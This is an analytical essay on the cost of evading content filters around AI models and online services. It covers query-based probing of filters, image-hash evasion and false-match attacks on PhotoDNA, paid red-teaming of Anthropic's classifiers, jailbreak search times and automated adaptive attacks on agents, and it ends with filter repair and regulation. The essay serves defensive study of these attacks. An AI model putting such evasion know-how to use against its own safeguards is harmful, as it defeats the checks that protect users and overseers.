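Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, gave attack cost a formal definition. The attacker has an ideal input *x*⁰, the one they would send if there were no filter. A cost function *a*(*x*) measures how much worse another input *x* is for the attacker. The *minimal adversarial cost* is the lowest cost of any input that the filter allows:

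minimal adversarial cost = min *a*(*x*), over all inputs *x* that the filter allows

A simple cost function adds up the changes:

*a*(*x*) = Σ *aᵢ* |*xᵢ* − *xᵢ*⁰|

For an email, *xᵢ* is 1 if word *i* appears and 0 if it doesn't, and *aᵢ* is how much changing that word hurts the attacker.

In the toy spam filter, an email with "prize" and "click" has a total of 0.5, and the filter blocks anything at or above zero. Removing "click" lowers the total to −1.0, and removing "prize" lowers it to −1.5. Suppose removing "click" costs the spammer 1 and removing "prize" costs 4, because the prize is the sales pitch. The spammer can then evade the filter at a minimum cost of 1 by removing "click". Evading a rule that blocks the word "prize" would cost 4, or less if readers will accept a misspelling.

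An attacker has to find an evasion before using it, so Lowd and Meek also count the queries this takes. They assume the attacker starts with one blocked message and one allowed message, can submit others, and learns only whether the filter blocks them. They call a type of filter *learnable* if the attacker can always find an allowed message that requires the least sacrifice, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features and the size of the filter's description.

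Their model assumes every query is equally easy to make. A real service can make queries harder by limiting them or banning accounts that trigger too many blocks.

### What an attacker learns from each answer

Suppose a message contains 1,000 different words and one of them is on a blocklist. The attacker can submit half the words and see whether the filter blocks them to learn which half contains the listed word. Repeatedly halving the group that contains it finds the word in about log₂ 1,000, or 10, queries. No strategy based on yes-or-no answers can guarantee fewer, because no answer is guaranteed to rule out more than half the remaining words.

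Learning a whole list takes longer. Lowd and Meek show that one query per feature is enough to learn any rule that blocks inputs containing any feature on a list, so an attacker could test a vocabulary of 20,000 words in 20,000 queries. But most attackers need to know only about the words in their own message. What they learn is exact and stays valid in every message until someone edits the list.

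A classifier usually has no single trigger word for an attacker to find, because it can block text based on many small pieces of evidence combined. If the threshold is 0.5 and the service returns only a verdict, an attacker who lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.6 sees no change. If the service also returns the score, the attacker can see that the edit helped and build on it. Hiding the score doesn't help a service that uses a publicly downloadable classifier, because attackers can run their own copy.

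Hidden scores slow down an attack on a simple classifier but don't prevent it. Lowd and Meek prove that for a linear classifier with yes-or-no features, an attacker can always get within a factor of two of the minimal cost in a polynomial number of queries, provided that every change costs the same. They tried this on their two Hotmail spam filters, counting each added or disguised word as one change. These are the medians:

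| Filter | Words the attacker could use | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 | 23 | 261,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 common ones | 34 | 25,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 | 10 | 119,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 common ones | 12 | 10,000 |

Using the smaller vocabulary cut the number of queries by about 90% but required changing a few more words. The attacks never changed more than 1.5 times the minimum number of words. However, the medians exclude the 16% of naive Bayes runs and 28% of maximum-entropy runs in which the attack never started. Even the search that used the fewest queries took about a thousand times as many as finding one listed word among a thousand.

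A written rule can be harder to search than a classifier, though, because the difficulty depends on how a filter separates allowed inputs from blocked ones, not on whether a person wrote it. Lowd and Meek give the example of a rule that allows exactly two inputs. An attacker who knows one of them can find the other only by a lucky guess or by trying an exponential number of possibilities. The list of approved payees in the earlier payment rule is similar, since an attacker who sees a payment refused learns almost nothing about which names would pass.

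Attackers can also search for jailbreaks on open models, where they can make as many attempts as they like without risking an account. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* (2026) reports that jailbreaks found on small open models worked directly on frontier systems.

### The cost of passing two filters

If either filter can block, the attacker needs an input that both allow. Any such input passes the rule, so it costs at least the rule's minimal cost. It also passes the classifier, so it costs at least the classifier's:

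cost of passing both ≥ max(cost of passing the rule, cost of passing the classifier)

Suppose evading the rule takes 3 units of effort and evading the classifier takes 50. Evading both takes at least 50. The rule adds nothing if the input that gets past the classifier with the least effort also gets past the rule. This is probably common with word lists, because a request reworded enough to get past a good classifier may no longer contain the listed word.

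If the attacker needs a separate change for each filter, and neither change affects the other filter, evading both takes at most 53 units of effort, with 50 for the classifier and 3 for misspelling the word on the rule's list. The total can exceed 53 only if evading one filter makes the other harder to evade. For example, a misspelling might raise the classifier's score, as "vi@gra" did in retrained spam filters, and the attacker would then need another 20 units of rewording to lower it, for a total of 73. But an attacker who can replace the listed word with a code word for 10 units, without affecting the score, will do that instead, for a total of 60. The rule then adds 10 units to the effort of evading the classifier alone, and it adds that much only because the attacker has no easier way around it.

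The arrangement of the filters matters even more:

| Arrangement | What gets through | Cheapest attack |
|---|---|---|
| Either filter can block | Inputs that both allow | At least 50 |
| The rule sends its matches to the classifier, which decides | Inputs that either one allows | 3 |
| A phrase that costs 1 to add overrides the classifier | Inputs with the phrase, and inputs the classifier allows | 1 |

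In the second row, adding the rule cuts the attack cost from 50 to 3, because messages that avoid the listed words never reach the classifier. A word list at the front of a cascade can therefore make the system easier for an adaptive attacker to evade than it would be without the list.

The lower bound also fails when the system adds the filters' scores, as SpamAssassin does with its tests, because an input can then pass even if one filter alone would have blocked it.

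A rule can lengthen an attacker's search even if it doesn't make the easiest successful evasion any harder. Suppose one in 20 of an attacker's variants passes the rule and one in 50 passes the classifier, independently. If the error message shows which filter blocked the input, the attacker can work on each filter separately and needs about 20 + 50 = 70 attempts, provided the two solutions can be combined. If the message doesn't show which filter, the attacker has to find a variant that passes both at once, which takes about 20 × 50 = 1,000 attempts. The defender loses this advantage once the attacker knows what the rule blocks.

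### Deliberate evasion of image hashes

The effort needed to evade an image-hash filter depends heavily on what the attacker knows. *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, March 2026) gave the first mathematical description of a function whose hashes match PhotoDNA's on a large collection of test images.

With this description, they could alter a picture so that it looked the same to a person but had a hash far from the original's. They could also make a harmless picture match a listed one, which an attacker might use to incriminate the person who receives it. Their attacks succeeded all or nearly 100% of the time and took seconds or minutes on a laptop, while earlier attacks had needed hours on parallel machines. According to CyberInsider, Microsoft confirmed that at least some of the attacks work on the version of PhotoDNA now in use.

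Two years earlier, Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues had reached almost the opposite conclusion in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*. They called PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash notably robust. Their simulated attacker didn't know how the functions worked, but could submit an image and see its hash, up to about 5,000 times per picture. An evasion counted only if the picture stayed close to the original and a set share of the hash's bits changed. The table gives the success rate of the best attack on 100 photographs:

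| Function | At least 30% of bits changed | At least 10% of bits changed |
|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA | 92% | 100% |
| NeuralHash | 28% | 99% |
| PDQ | 1% | 64% |

The claim of robustness doesn't fit the PhotoDNA results, even at the researchers' preferred threshold of 30%. For PDQ, whether the claim holds depends on the threshold. The researchers chose 30% because most pairs of unrelated images differ by more than that, but a service that counted everything closer than 30% as a match would probably get many false matches against a list of millions. At a stricter threshold of 10%, the attacker would evade PDQ for about two-thirds of the pictures.

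The PhotoDNA column is also hard to apply to a real service, because counting the bits that differ can exaggerate small changes in the 144 numbers of a PhotoDNA hash. Going from 127 to 128, for instance, flips all eight bits, but a service that measures the distance between the numbers would register only a small change.

The two papers disagree mostly because their attackers knew different things. An attacker who has a formula for the hash can calculate how a small change to the picture will affect it, while one who doesn't has to estimate the effect from many trial changes. Madden and colleagues argue that individual hash bits behave too erratically for those estimates to be reliable. The results differ most for false matches. The attacker in Madden and colleagues' paper never brought a picture's hash within 10% of a chosen target, whereas Deryck and colleagues could produce exact matches.

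The limit of 5,000 queries was also partly practical, because the hashing software ran slowly. An earlier attack on PDQ that Madden and colleagues cite used up to eight million queries and succeeded for 73% of pictures, even by the 30% standard. Anyone with the leaked PhotoDNA code that Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel used can run it privately for as long as they like. By contrast, someone who can test a picture only by uploading it learns little from each attempt and may be reported to the police if the picture matches.

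Madden and colleagues found that a defence that flips a random tenth of the bits reduced the best attack's success rate on PhotoDNA from 92% to 27% by the 30% standard, but the rate stayed at 100% by the 10% standard. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) tests a defence called DualShield on eight perceptual hash systems, against a black-box attacker limited to 1,500 queries. Surviving that test would be useful evidence that a defence works against attackers who have to go through a service, but weak evidence that it works against attackers with their own copy of the software.

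A classifier that recognises abuse images might do more than a better hash to make evasion harder. The altered picture still shows the same scene, and there is no particular reason to expect an alteration designed to change its hash to lower a classifier's score. The attacker might then have to evade the hash and the classifier separately, although none of these papers tested that.

### Paying people to attack a classifier

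Some of the most detailed measurements for filters around language models come from companies that paid people to attack their filters. Anthropic trained its Constitutional Classifiers on synthetic examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 people to find a *universal jailbreak*, a single approach that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. They focused on these because making a weapon involves many steps, and a non-expert can't easily tell which answers are wrong.

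The participants could earn up to $15,000 for getting answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody got all ten answers with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, and nobody got more than six with a similar level of detail to the unguarded model's.

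One participant seemed to have succeeded, but the cause was an error in the surrounding software, which kept sending up to 128 tokens of text after the classifier flagged the answer. An attacker can exploit this kind of error instead of beating the classifier, if that is easier.

The 4,720 hours were spent attacking a prototype that refused far more requests than a public service could tolerate. The 23.7% increase in computation comes from a later, more practical version, which raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The researchers tested that version with automated attacks and didn't repeat the human testing. The paper therefore doesn't show that one system both resisted human attackers for that long and kept refusals low.

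*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) repeated the human tests on four systems. It counted a bypass as high-risk if it drew answers to more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the unguarded model's detail. Computation is relative to the first system.

| System | High-risk bypasses | Attempts | Attempts per bypass | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
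| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 53,000 | 100% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 2 | 226,000 | 113,000 | 150% |
| Cascade of two such classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 114,000 | 27.8% |
| Cascade that starts with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 198,000 | 3.5% |

The last system, which refused 0.05% of queries on real traffic, went through about 1,736 hours of attacks. The person who found the one high-risk bypass needed 30 hours. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four bypasses, so finding only one is encouraging but could be luck. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the questions and rewards changed between tests. The evidence for the saving in computation is much stronger than the evidence for the gain in security.

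A bounty programme can also miss bypasses that more skilled attackers would find. No participant found a way to get all eight answers from the two-classifier cascade, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

In the probe-based system, the second stage checks only the messages that the probe sends it, so an attacker could try to evade the probe alone. But the probe sends on about 5.5% of traffic, roughly a hundred times the share that the system finally refuses, so a message has to look quite harmless to avoid the second stage.

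Cunningham and colleagues also compared how the probe and separate classifiers ranked about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges. The probe agreed less with a separate classifier than two separate classifiers agreed with each other, and combining the probe with the small classifier let the fewest attacks through. This is good evidence that the two complement each other on attacks people have already written, but an attacker who knows about both could look for a new attack that evades them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to get past 12 defences, usually more than 90% of the time, although attacks had a near-zero reported success rate in the original tests of most of those defences.

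### The price of a less useful answer

A jailbreak that gets past a filter may also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues measured this by applying two jailbreaks that had worked against the older classifiers to GPQA Diamond, a set of hard four-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without a jailbreak, 32.3% with one jailbreak and 49% with the other.

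Guessing would get 25% right, so the first jailbreak left the model with only about 15% of its advantage over guessing, while the second left about half. An attacker using the first would get mostly wrong answers and might not be able to tell which were right. However, the large difference between the two suggests that an attacker who keeps looking could find a jailbreak that reduces accuracy less.

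The helpfulness an attacker loses by disguising a request belongs in the cost function *a*(*x*), but counts of successful bypasses usually leave it out. A filter that misses some disguises may still be valuable if those disguises make the model much less helpful.

### Expert hours and dollars

Outside testers also measure how much effort an attack takes, usually against a company's safeguards as a whole. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that the institute's testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined. However, the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

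Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, reports that the time needed to find a jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours. Davies also reports that a jailbreak took 5 hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content, most likely because developers concentrate their strongest filters on a few topics. More capable models were generally not much harder to jailbreak, since scores on capability tests explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance.

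These hours are not comparable with Anthropic's 4,720, because the institute measured how long experts took to succeed, while Anthropic added up the time of everyone who tried, most of whom failed. The 30 hours spent on the single bypass of Anthropic's newer system are a closer comparison, although the attackers and the definition of success differed.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four models. The cost was under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the testers did not get reliable help from Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker with a larger budget might still succeed against those two. The test covers each model's refusals and filters together, so it can't show how much of the difference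 comes from the filters.

All these figures measure what it takes to find a jailbreak, and using one afterwards can take much less. Seven hours of work spread over 100 questions comes to about four minutes per question. If the person who finds the jailbreak publishes it, other people can copy it without doing any of that work until the company blocks it.

### Automated attackers

Expert time becomes a less useful measure of how hard a filter is to evade as software takes over the search for attacks. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had language models attack AI agents in 21 scenarios. The attacking model could read the agent's earlier responses and change its approach, for up to 15 rounds. Attacks succeeded 0–1% of the time on the first attempt and 8.3–19.0% over all the rounds.

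Repetition alone could explain much of this increase, since an independent 1% chance per round adds up to 14% over 15 rounds, though the highest rate, 19.0%, is somewhat above that. A test that gives the attacker one attempt will greatly underestimate the risk to a service that allows 15.

The agents in this test had no memory of earlier rounds. A service that counts blocked attempts on each account could stop the attack early, so a simple account rule may help more here than another text filter.

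Attacks also transferred only partly between models. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall attack success rates of 8.3% and 11.1%, but in one scenario the attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% of the time against GPT-5.4. Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many different successful attacks as the best one alone. A company that tests its filters with a single automated attacker will therefore probably miss weaknesses that another would find.

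### A limit on filters weaker than the model

The measured effort of evading a filter can rise as defences improve, but there is a theoretical limit on what some filters can achieve. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) considers prompt filters that run much faster than the model they protect. It proves that for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a model for which harmful prompts can be written that no such filter can distinguish from the harmless ones. Writing these harmful prompts takes about as long as writing the harmless ones.

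The proof assumes that *time-lock puzzles* exist. These are locked messages that are quick to create but take a fixed amount of computation to open. Cryptographers have proposed building them from a long chain of calculations in which each step needs the result of the one before, so using more computers doesn't open the puzzle faster. In the proof, the model does enough computation to open the puzzle and follow the hidden instruction. The filter stops long before that and can't detect that there is an instruction.

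Combining a word list with a small classifier doesn't avoid this result, because the two together form a single filter. If each runs much faster than the model, the pair does too.

The assumption about speed is realistic, since companies want their filters to cost much less to run than their models. The model in the proof is less realistic, because Ball and colleagues construct it specifically to open such puzzles. They acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived, but point out that some flaws in cryptography and software looked just as artificial until someone exploited them. In 2016, for example, attackers used such a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts to steal over $60 million.

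The theorem by Ball and colleagues supports the claim that no method of building fast prompt filters can work for every possible model. This is narrower than their conclusion that filters outside a model can't make it safe. The theorem doesn't show that any particular model now in use has a weakness that defeats such filters, or how much effort finding one would take.

A second theorem covers filters that check the model's answers, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. But it concerns harm that is difficult to recognise from the answer, such as a business plan with a hidden discriminatory effect. Ball and colleagues agree that an output filter is easy to build when the harm is easy to recognise, as in a plainly written bomb recipe.

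These results don't apply to probes, because probes read the model's own activations. If the model solves a puzzle while processing a prompt, a probe can use the solution without repeating the work. This is a reason to prefer probes to small external classifiers, but it doesn't prove that a probe would detect what the model found.

### Are rules brittle but cheap to repair?

Supporters of rules can accept that rules are easy to evade but argue that they are also easy to fix. If someone discovers that "ombbi" gets past the list, an employee can add it in a minute, and it will no longer get through.

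The reply is weaker when the attacker's next move is just as easy. Replacing one letter of "ombi" with another gives 100 possible spellings, not counting added or missing letters. An attacker can try a new one with each message and knows at once whether it worked, while the company first has to notice that something got through. The looser rule described earlier would cover all 100 spellings but cause more false alarms.

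Hash lists have the same problem. Adding the hash of an altered photograph blocks copies of that version, but someone using Deryck and colleagues' method can make another version within minutes. A lasting fix would need a better hash function, and organisations would have to rehash every image on their lists.

Repairing a classifier takes more work than updating a rule-based filter, but it can deal with many attacks at once. Anthropic's testers found disguises that worked because separate classifiers checked the prompt and the answer, so the company switched to a classifier that reads them together. The number of attempts per high-risk bypass then roughly doubled. A list of known disguises would not have covered new ones.

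Quick fixes are most valuable when the attacker has few alternatives or isn't looking for any. Many people who misuse a service will copy a published jailbreak instead of developing their own. A rule that blocks the jailbreak's exact text can stop them while the company retrains its classifier, even though a skilled attacker would need only a few minutes to change the wording.

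## Updating, explaining and auditing each kind of filter

Suppose a picture of a fake pharmacy label starts circulating online. The label contains a request for a recipe for "blue festival pills", a nickname for the invented drug ombi. When people upload the picture to the chat service, the model answers. The company's filters already read text in images, so the company can fix this by adding the nickname to its word list, adding the picture's hash to a list of blocked images, or retraining its classifier on examples of the attack.

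### Three repairs for one evasion

The times below are rough estimates for a company that controls its own filters.

| Repair | Time | Who can do it | What else it stops | What it may break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the phrase to the word list | Minutes | Anyone allowed to edit the list | The same phrase in other messages | Questions from someone who has swallowed a pill and needs help |
| Add the picture's hash | Minutes, once a person has checked the picture | A reviewer with access to the list | Copies and lightly edited copies | Every copy of a harmless picture, if the entry is wrong |
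| Retrain the classifier | Hours to weeks, with labelling and testing | Staff with the training data and machine-learning skills | Rewordings, and perhaps related tricks | Decisions on unrelated messages |

A company that rents its classifier usually can't retrain it, so it has to settle for a rule or wait for the supplier to update the classifier. A model that takes a written policy as input, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, is a partial exception, because an employee can edit the policy in minutes and then test the result.

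Retraining can work with very few real examples. *Rapid Response* (2024) tested a method in which a language model writes many variations on a few observed jailbreaks, and the developer trains a classifier on the variations. After one example of each jailbreaking strategy, the best version cut the success rate of attacks of the same kinds more than 240-fold, and of attacks from outside that set more than 15-fold. Refusals of harmless questions rose modestly.

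Those results cover only the period after the defender has an example. The benchmark supplied the examples, but a real company has to find them, and *Rapid Response* names real-time detection of jailbreaks as a subject for further research. *JailbreaksOverTime*, the 2025 study of weekly retraining, also tried to shorten this search by testing whether a suspicious prompt could make a model answer other requests already known to be harmful. A monitor based on this test missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, more than the retrained detector did, but it found some new kinds that the detector had overlooked.

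The time it takes to notice an attack can matter more than the time it takes to repair the filter:

exposure = time to notice + time to repair + time to roll out

If the company takes 14 days to notice the pharmacy label, it is exposed for about 14 days if it then makes a one-hour edit to the word list, or 17 days if it spends three days retraining the classifier. If it notices within a day, it is exposed for about one day or four. The quick edit therefore reduces exposure by the largest proportion when the company already spots attacks quickly.

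A company that uses a rule as a stopgap while it retrains its classifier should give the rule an expiry date, because temporary rules tend to stay in place, as OpenAI's block on certain names did.

### Running the old tests again

A repair can undo an earlier one. Suppose the company made its filter delete spaces to catch "o m b i", and a user then complains that it blocked "deaf from birth", which contains "ombi" once the spaces are removed. An employee fixes the false alarm by keeping the spaces, and "o m b i" gets through again. Nobody will notice unless the company saved "o m b i" as a test case and runs it after every change.

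Retraining a classifier can change any of its weights, so the side effects are harder to foresee. Suppose the old version caught 900 of 1,000 saved attacks and the new one catches 930. The new version may catch 60 attacks that the old one missed but miss 30 that the old one caught. Those 30 are a particular problem because people have already written them and may have published them. Comparing the two versions' verdicts on each attack would reveal these losses, which the totals don't show.

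The saved tests should also include harmless messages, and a few hundred are not enough. If an update raises the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.5%, a test with 300 harmless messages has a 22% chance of producing no false alarms. With 10,000 messages, the company would expect about 50 false alarms instead of 10, a difference that is easy to notice. A log-only trial on live traffic is an easy way to test that many messages.

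Old tests also need to be rerun when the filter stays the same but something around it changes. New software for reading text in images might pass different characters to the word list. A more capable AI model might decode a request that its predecessor couldn't, so an encoding that used to be useless to attackers could start to work.

If a classifier catches a saved attack it was trained on, that is weak evidence that it will catch new ones, so developers still need a separate test set.

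### Explaining a flag

If the pharmacy label triggers the word list, the company's log can record the phrase that matched, the rule, and who added the rule and when. A hash match can identify the listed file and the organisation that supplied its hash. A classifier's log may contain only a score, such as 0.91.

Developers can investigate a score by removing parts of the input and scoring the rest. In the toy spam filter this gives an exact answer, because "prize" always adds 2.0 to the total. In a neural network, the effect of removing one word depends on the other words, so two reasonable methods can give different explanations. A language model can output reasons for its decision, but some of them may have played no part in it.

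A rule's clear record of why it blocked something helps users only if the company shares it. ChatGPT gave users no reason when it stopped conversations at a blocked name, although the cause was a single entry on a list. The EU's Digital Services Act partly addresses this problem by generally requiring hosting services that remove a user's content to give reasons and disclose whether automated tools detected it. Online platforms also can't leave decisions on complaints entirely to software.

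### Two fathers and their doctors

An explanation matters most when the accusation is serious. In 2022, Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times on two fathers who had photographed their young sons' genitals because medical staff needed to see an infection. The photographs were new, so no hash list could have contained them. Google's classifier flagged them, and the company reported both men and closed their accounts.

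One of the fathers, in San Francisco, lost his email, family photographs and phone number, which were all with Google. The police investigated him and concluded that no crime had occurred, though the investigator couldn't reach him because his phone number and email address no longer worked. Google still refused to restore his account. Police in Houston cleared the second father, who didn't get his account back either.

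Human review didn't prevent these mistakes. Google told the newspaper that its reviewers hadn't seen a rash or redness in the San Francisco father's photographs. A nurse had asked for the pictures, which would have cleared him, but neither the classifier nor the reviewers could learn that from the images. The lawyer Graham Smith argues in SCL's *Ofcom's Proactive Technology Measures* (2025) that for many offences, guilt can depend on information from outside the platform, which an automated filter doesn't have. Users can supply that information in an appeal, but this helps only if the company is willing to consider it.

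More recent cases are harder to trace to a particular kind of filter. In 2025, the BBC reported that Meta had wrongly accused several Instagram users of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation and banned them. Meta restored their accounts after the BBC raised the cases but declined to comment on them, so it is unclear whether a classifier, a bad match or a reviewer was at fault.

### Auditing a list that nobody may see

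A hash match would give an accused person a more specific accusation to answer, but they couldn't check it. Organisations keep lists of abuse-image hashes secret, partly because offenders could use a public list to test which pictures would pass. The images themselves are illegal to possess in most countries, so the accused can't compare their photograph with the listed one. The company often can't either, because it has only the hash. Someone at the organisation that reviewed the original has to make the comparison.

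An outside auditor with legal access can check a list on everyone's behalf. NCMEC hired the company Concentrix to do this in 2023. Concentrix found that 99.99% of the images and videos it reviewed met the legal definition of abuse material. If the same rate held for the nine million or so hashes that NCMEC has shared, about 900 would be wrong.

A small audit can't show that a list is almost free of errors. If an auditor checks 300 random entries from a list of nine million and finds no errors, up to about 1% of the list, or 90,000 entries, could still be wrong. To rule out an error rate above 0.01%, the auditor would need to check about 30,000 entries and find no errors. Even a list with no errors could still match unrelated pictures. Organisations also keep adding entries, so an audit slowly goes out of date.

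Auditors can inspect the entries in a list, but they have to test a classifier on labelled examples, and the results hold only for similar content and the version tested. This difference is one reason lawmakers treat known and new material differently.

### Britain extends its rules to new material

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, writes codes of practice under the Online Safety Act 2023. A service can follow the measures in a code or use others that work equally well. The first code on illegal content, from December 2024, recommended matching uploads and links against lists of known child abuse material. According to SCL, Ofcom had also proposed approximate keyword matching to detect some kinds of fraud, but left it out of the code.

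Ofcom next recommended hash matching for intimate images shared without consent, in a decision set out in May in *Detecting intimate image abuse* (2026). The measure took effect on 30 September, and by late October Ofcom had opened investigations into two adult services, according to the law firm Reed Smith's running summary, *UK Online Safety Act 2023*. The code addresses several weaknesses of hash lists by setting expectations for updating the database, managing false alarms, reviewing the technology's effectiveness and having people check an appropriate share of the matches.

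Ofcom's *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026) announced further measures on 16 November. They extend hash matching for child abuse images to pornography sites and introduce it for terrorist material, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026). The department also quotes the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that compiles hash lists, welcoming services' new responsibility to stop *unknown* abuse material from spreading. Hash matching alone can't meet that responsibility. The government was due to put the measures before Parliament the same day, a stage before they take effect.

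In its 2025 draft, Ofcom asked services using classifiers for new material to strike "an appropriate balance between precision and recall" and to have people review an appropriate proportion of detections. It also wanted outputs that people could understand well enough to judge and account for. The draft set no maximum for false alarms. Smith objects that two similar services could reach opposite conclusions about how much lawful speech they may block, so users can't predict what will happen to their posts. Ofcom acknowledged that the effect on free expression could vary significantly between services.

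Smith is right that the draft is hard to predict, but a fixed minimum for precision would be a poor remedy, because precision depends heavily on how common the harmful content is. A limit on false alarms per million harmless items would avoid most of that problem. Ofcom has shown some interest in numerical standards elsewhere, consulting in *Technology Notices* (2024) on minimum standards of accuracy for technology that it could require services to use against terrorist and child abuse content.

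The draft also treated a detection as only a "reason to suspect" that content is illegal. The Act sets a higher standard, "reasonable grounds to infer", for a service to judge content illegal. A service can therefore use a classifier's score to start a review, but shouldn't decide the outcome on the score alone.

### The European dispute over known and new images

EU privacy law generally forbids messaging services from scanning private messages. Since 2021, a temporary exemption has allowed them to voluntarily look for child abuse material, and in early 2026 the European Parliament and the national governments disagreed about renewing it.

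In March, Parliament wanted to keep the exemption but narrow it. Its position, summarised in the European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive*, would have let services search for previously unidentified images only in targeted cases, after a user, a trusted reporter or an authority had made a concrete report. According to Help Net Security's *EU Parliament backs extension of CSAM detection rules until 2027*, Birgit Sippel, who led the work in Parliament, argued that limiting the exemption to known, hashed images and material raised by flaggers would help it survive in court. More than 800 scientists and researchers went further, writing in an open letter that current systems can't reliably detect even known material at the scale of hundreds of millions of users.

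The statistics favour Parliament's distinction, at least for false alarms. Take a classifier that catches 90% of abuse images and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones:

| Images checked | Abuse images among them | Correct flags | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 from ordinary messages | 3 | about 3 | about 1,000 |
| 1,000 from reported cases | 100 | 90 | about 1 |

Running the classifier only after a report removes nearly all the false alarms. However, the classifier then never examines unreported abuse, and finding such abuse is the main argument for using one.

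The governments wanted to renew the exemption unchanged until 2028, and talks collapsed on 16 March, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026). Ten days later, Parliament rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228. The exemption lapsed on 3 April, which left services without this legal basis for scanning, even for known images.

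In July, the proposal returned to Parliament for a second reading. Members voted 314 to 276 to reject it, short of the 360 votes needed, according to the European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of the ePrivacy Directive*. Parliament instead amended the text to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. The Council of the EU (2026), which represents the national governments, accepted the amendments on 23 July. The new expiry date is 3 April 2028, according to CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection*.

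The July compromise therefore centred on encryption, while the March dispute had also been about new images. A recital in the text, available from the legal database Europalov, describes hashing for images and videos, and classifiers and other AI for text or data about who contacted whom. Negotiations on a permanent law are still under way.

### China asks for both kinds of filter

Chinese rules for generative AI specify which kinds of filter developers should use. TC260-003, a technical document that the national cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024, calls for a library of at least 10,000 keywords covering 17 types of risk, most of them political content or discrimination. It also calls for classification models that cover all 31 types of risk on its list, including infringements of privacy and commercial secrets. Under the document, developers should clean training data with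 a combination of keywords, classifiers and manual spot checks.

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced this document on 1 November 2025 and also calls for both a keyword library and classification models. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but developers use it to prepare for the security assessment that regulators expect before a public launch.

An inspector can easily verify the number of keywords, but that number doesn't measure how much harmful content the list catches. Judging a list by its length can also encourage developers to add poor entries. At the rate of innocent matches assumed earlier for a list of 400 terms, a service that blocked every match on 10,000 terms could stop up to 100,000 harmless messages in every million. A list that loose would probably fail another TC260-003 requirement, that a model refuse no more than 5% of the test questions it ought to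 answer.
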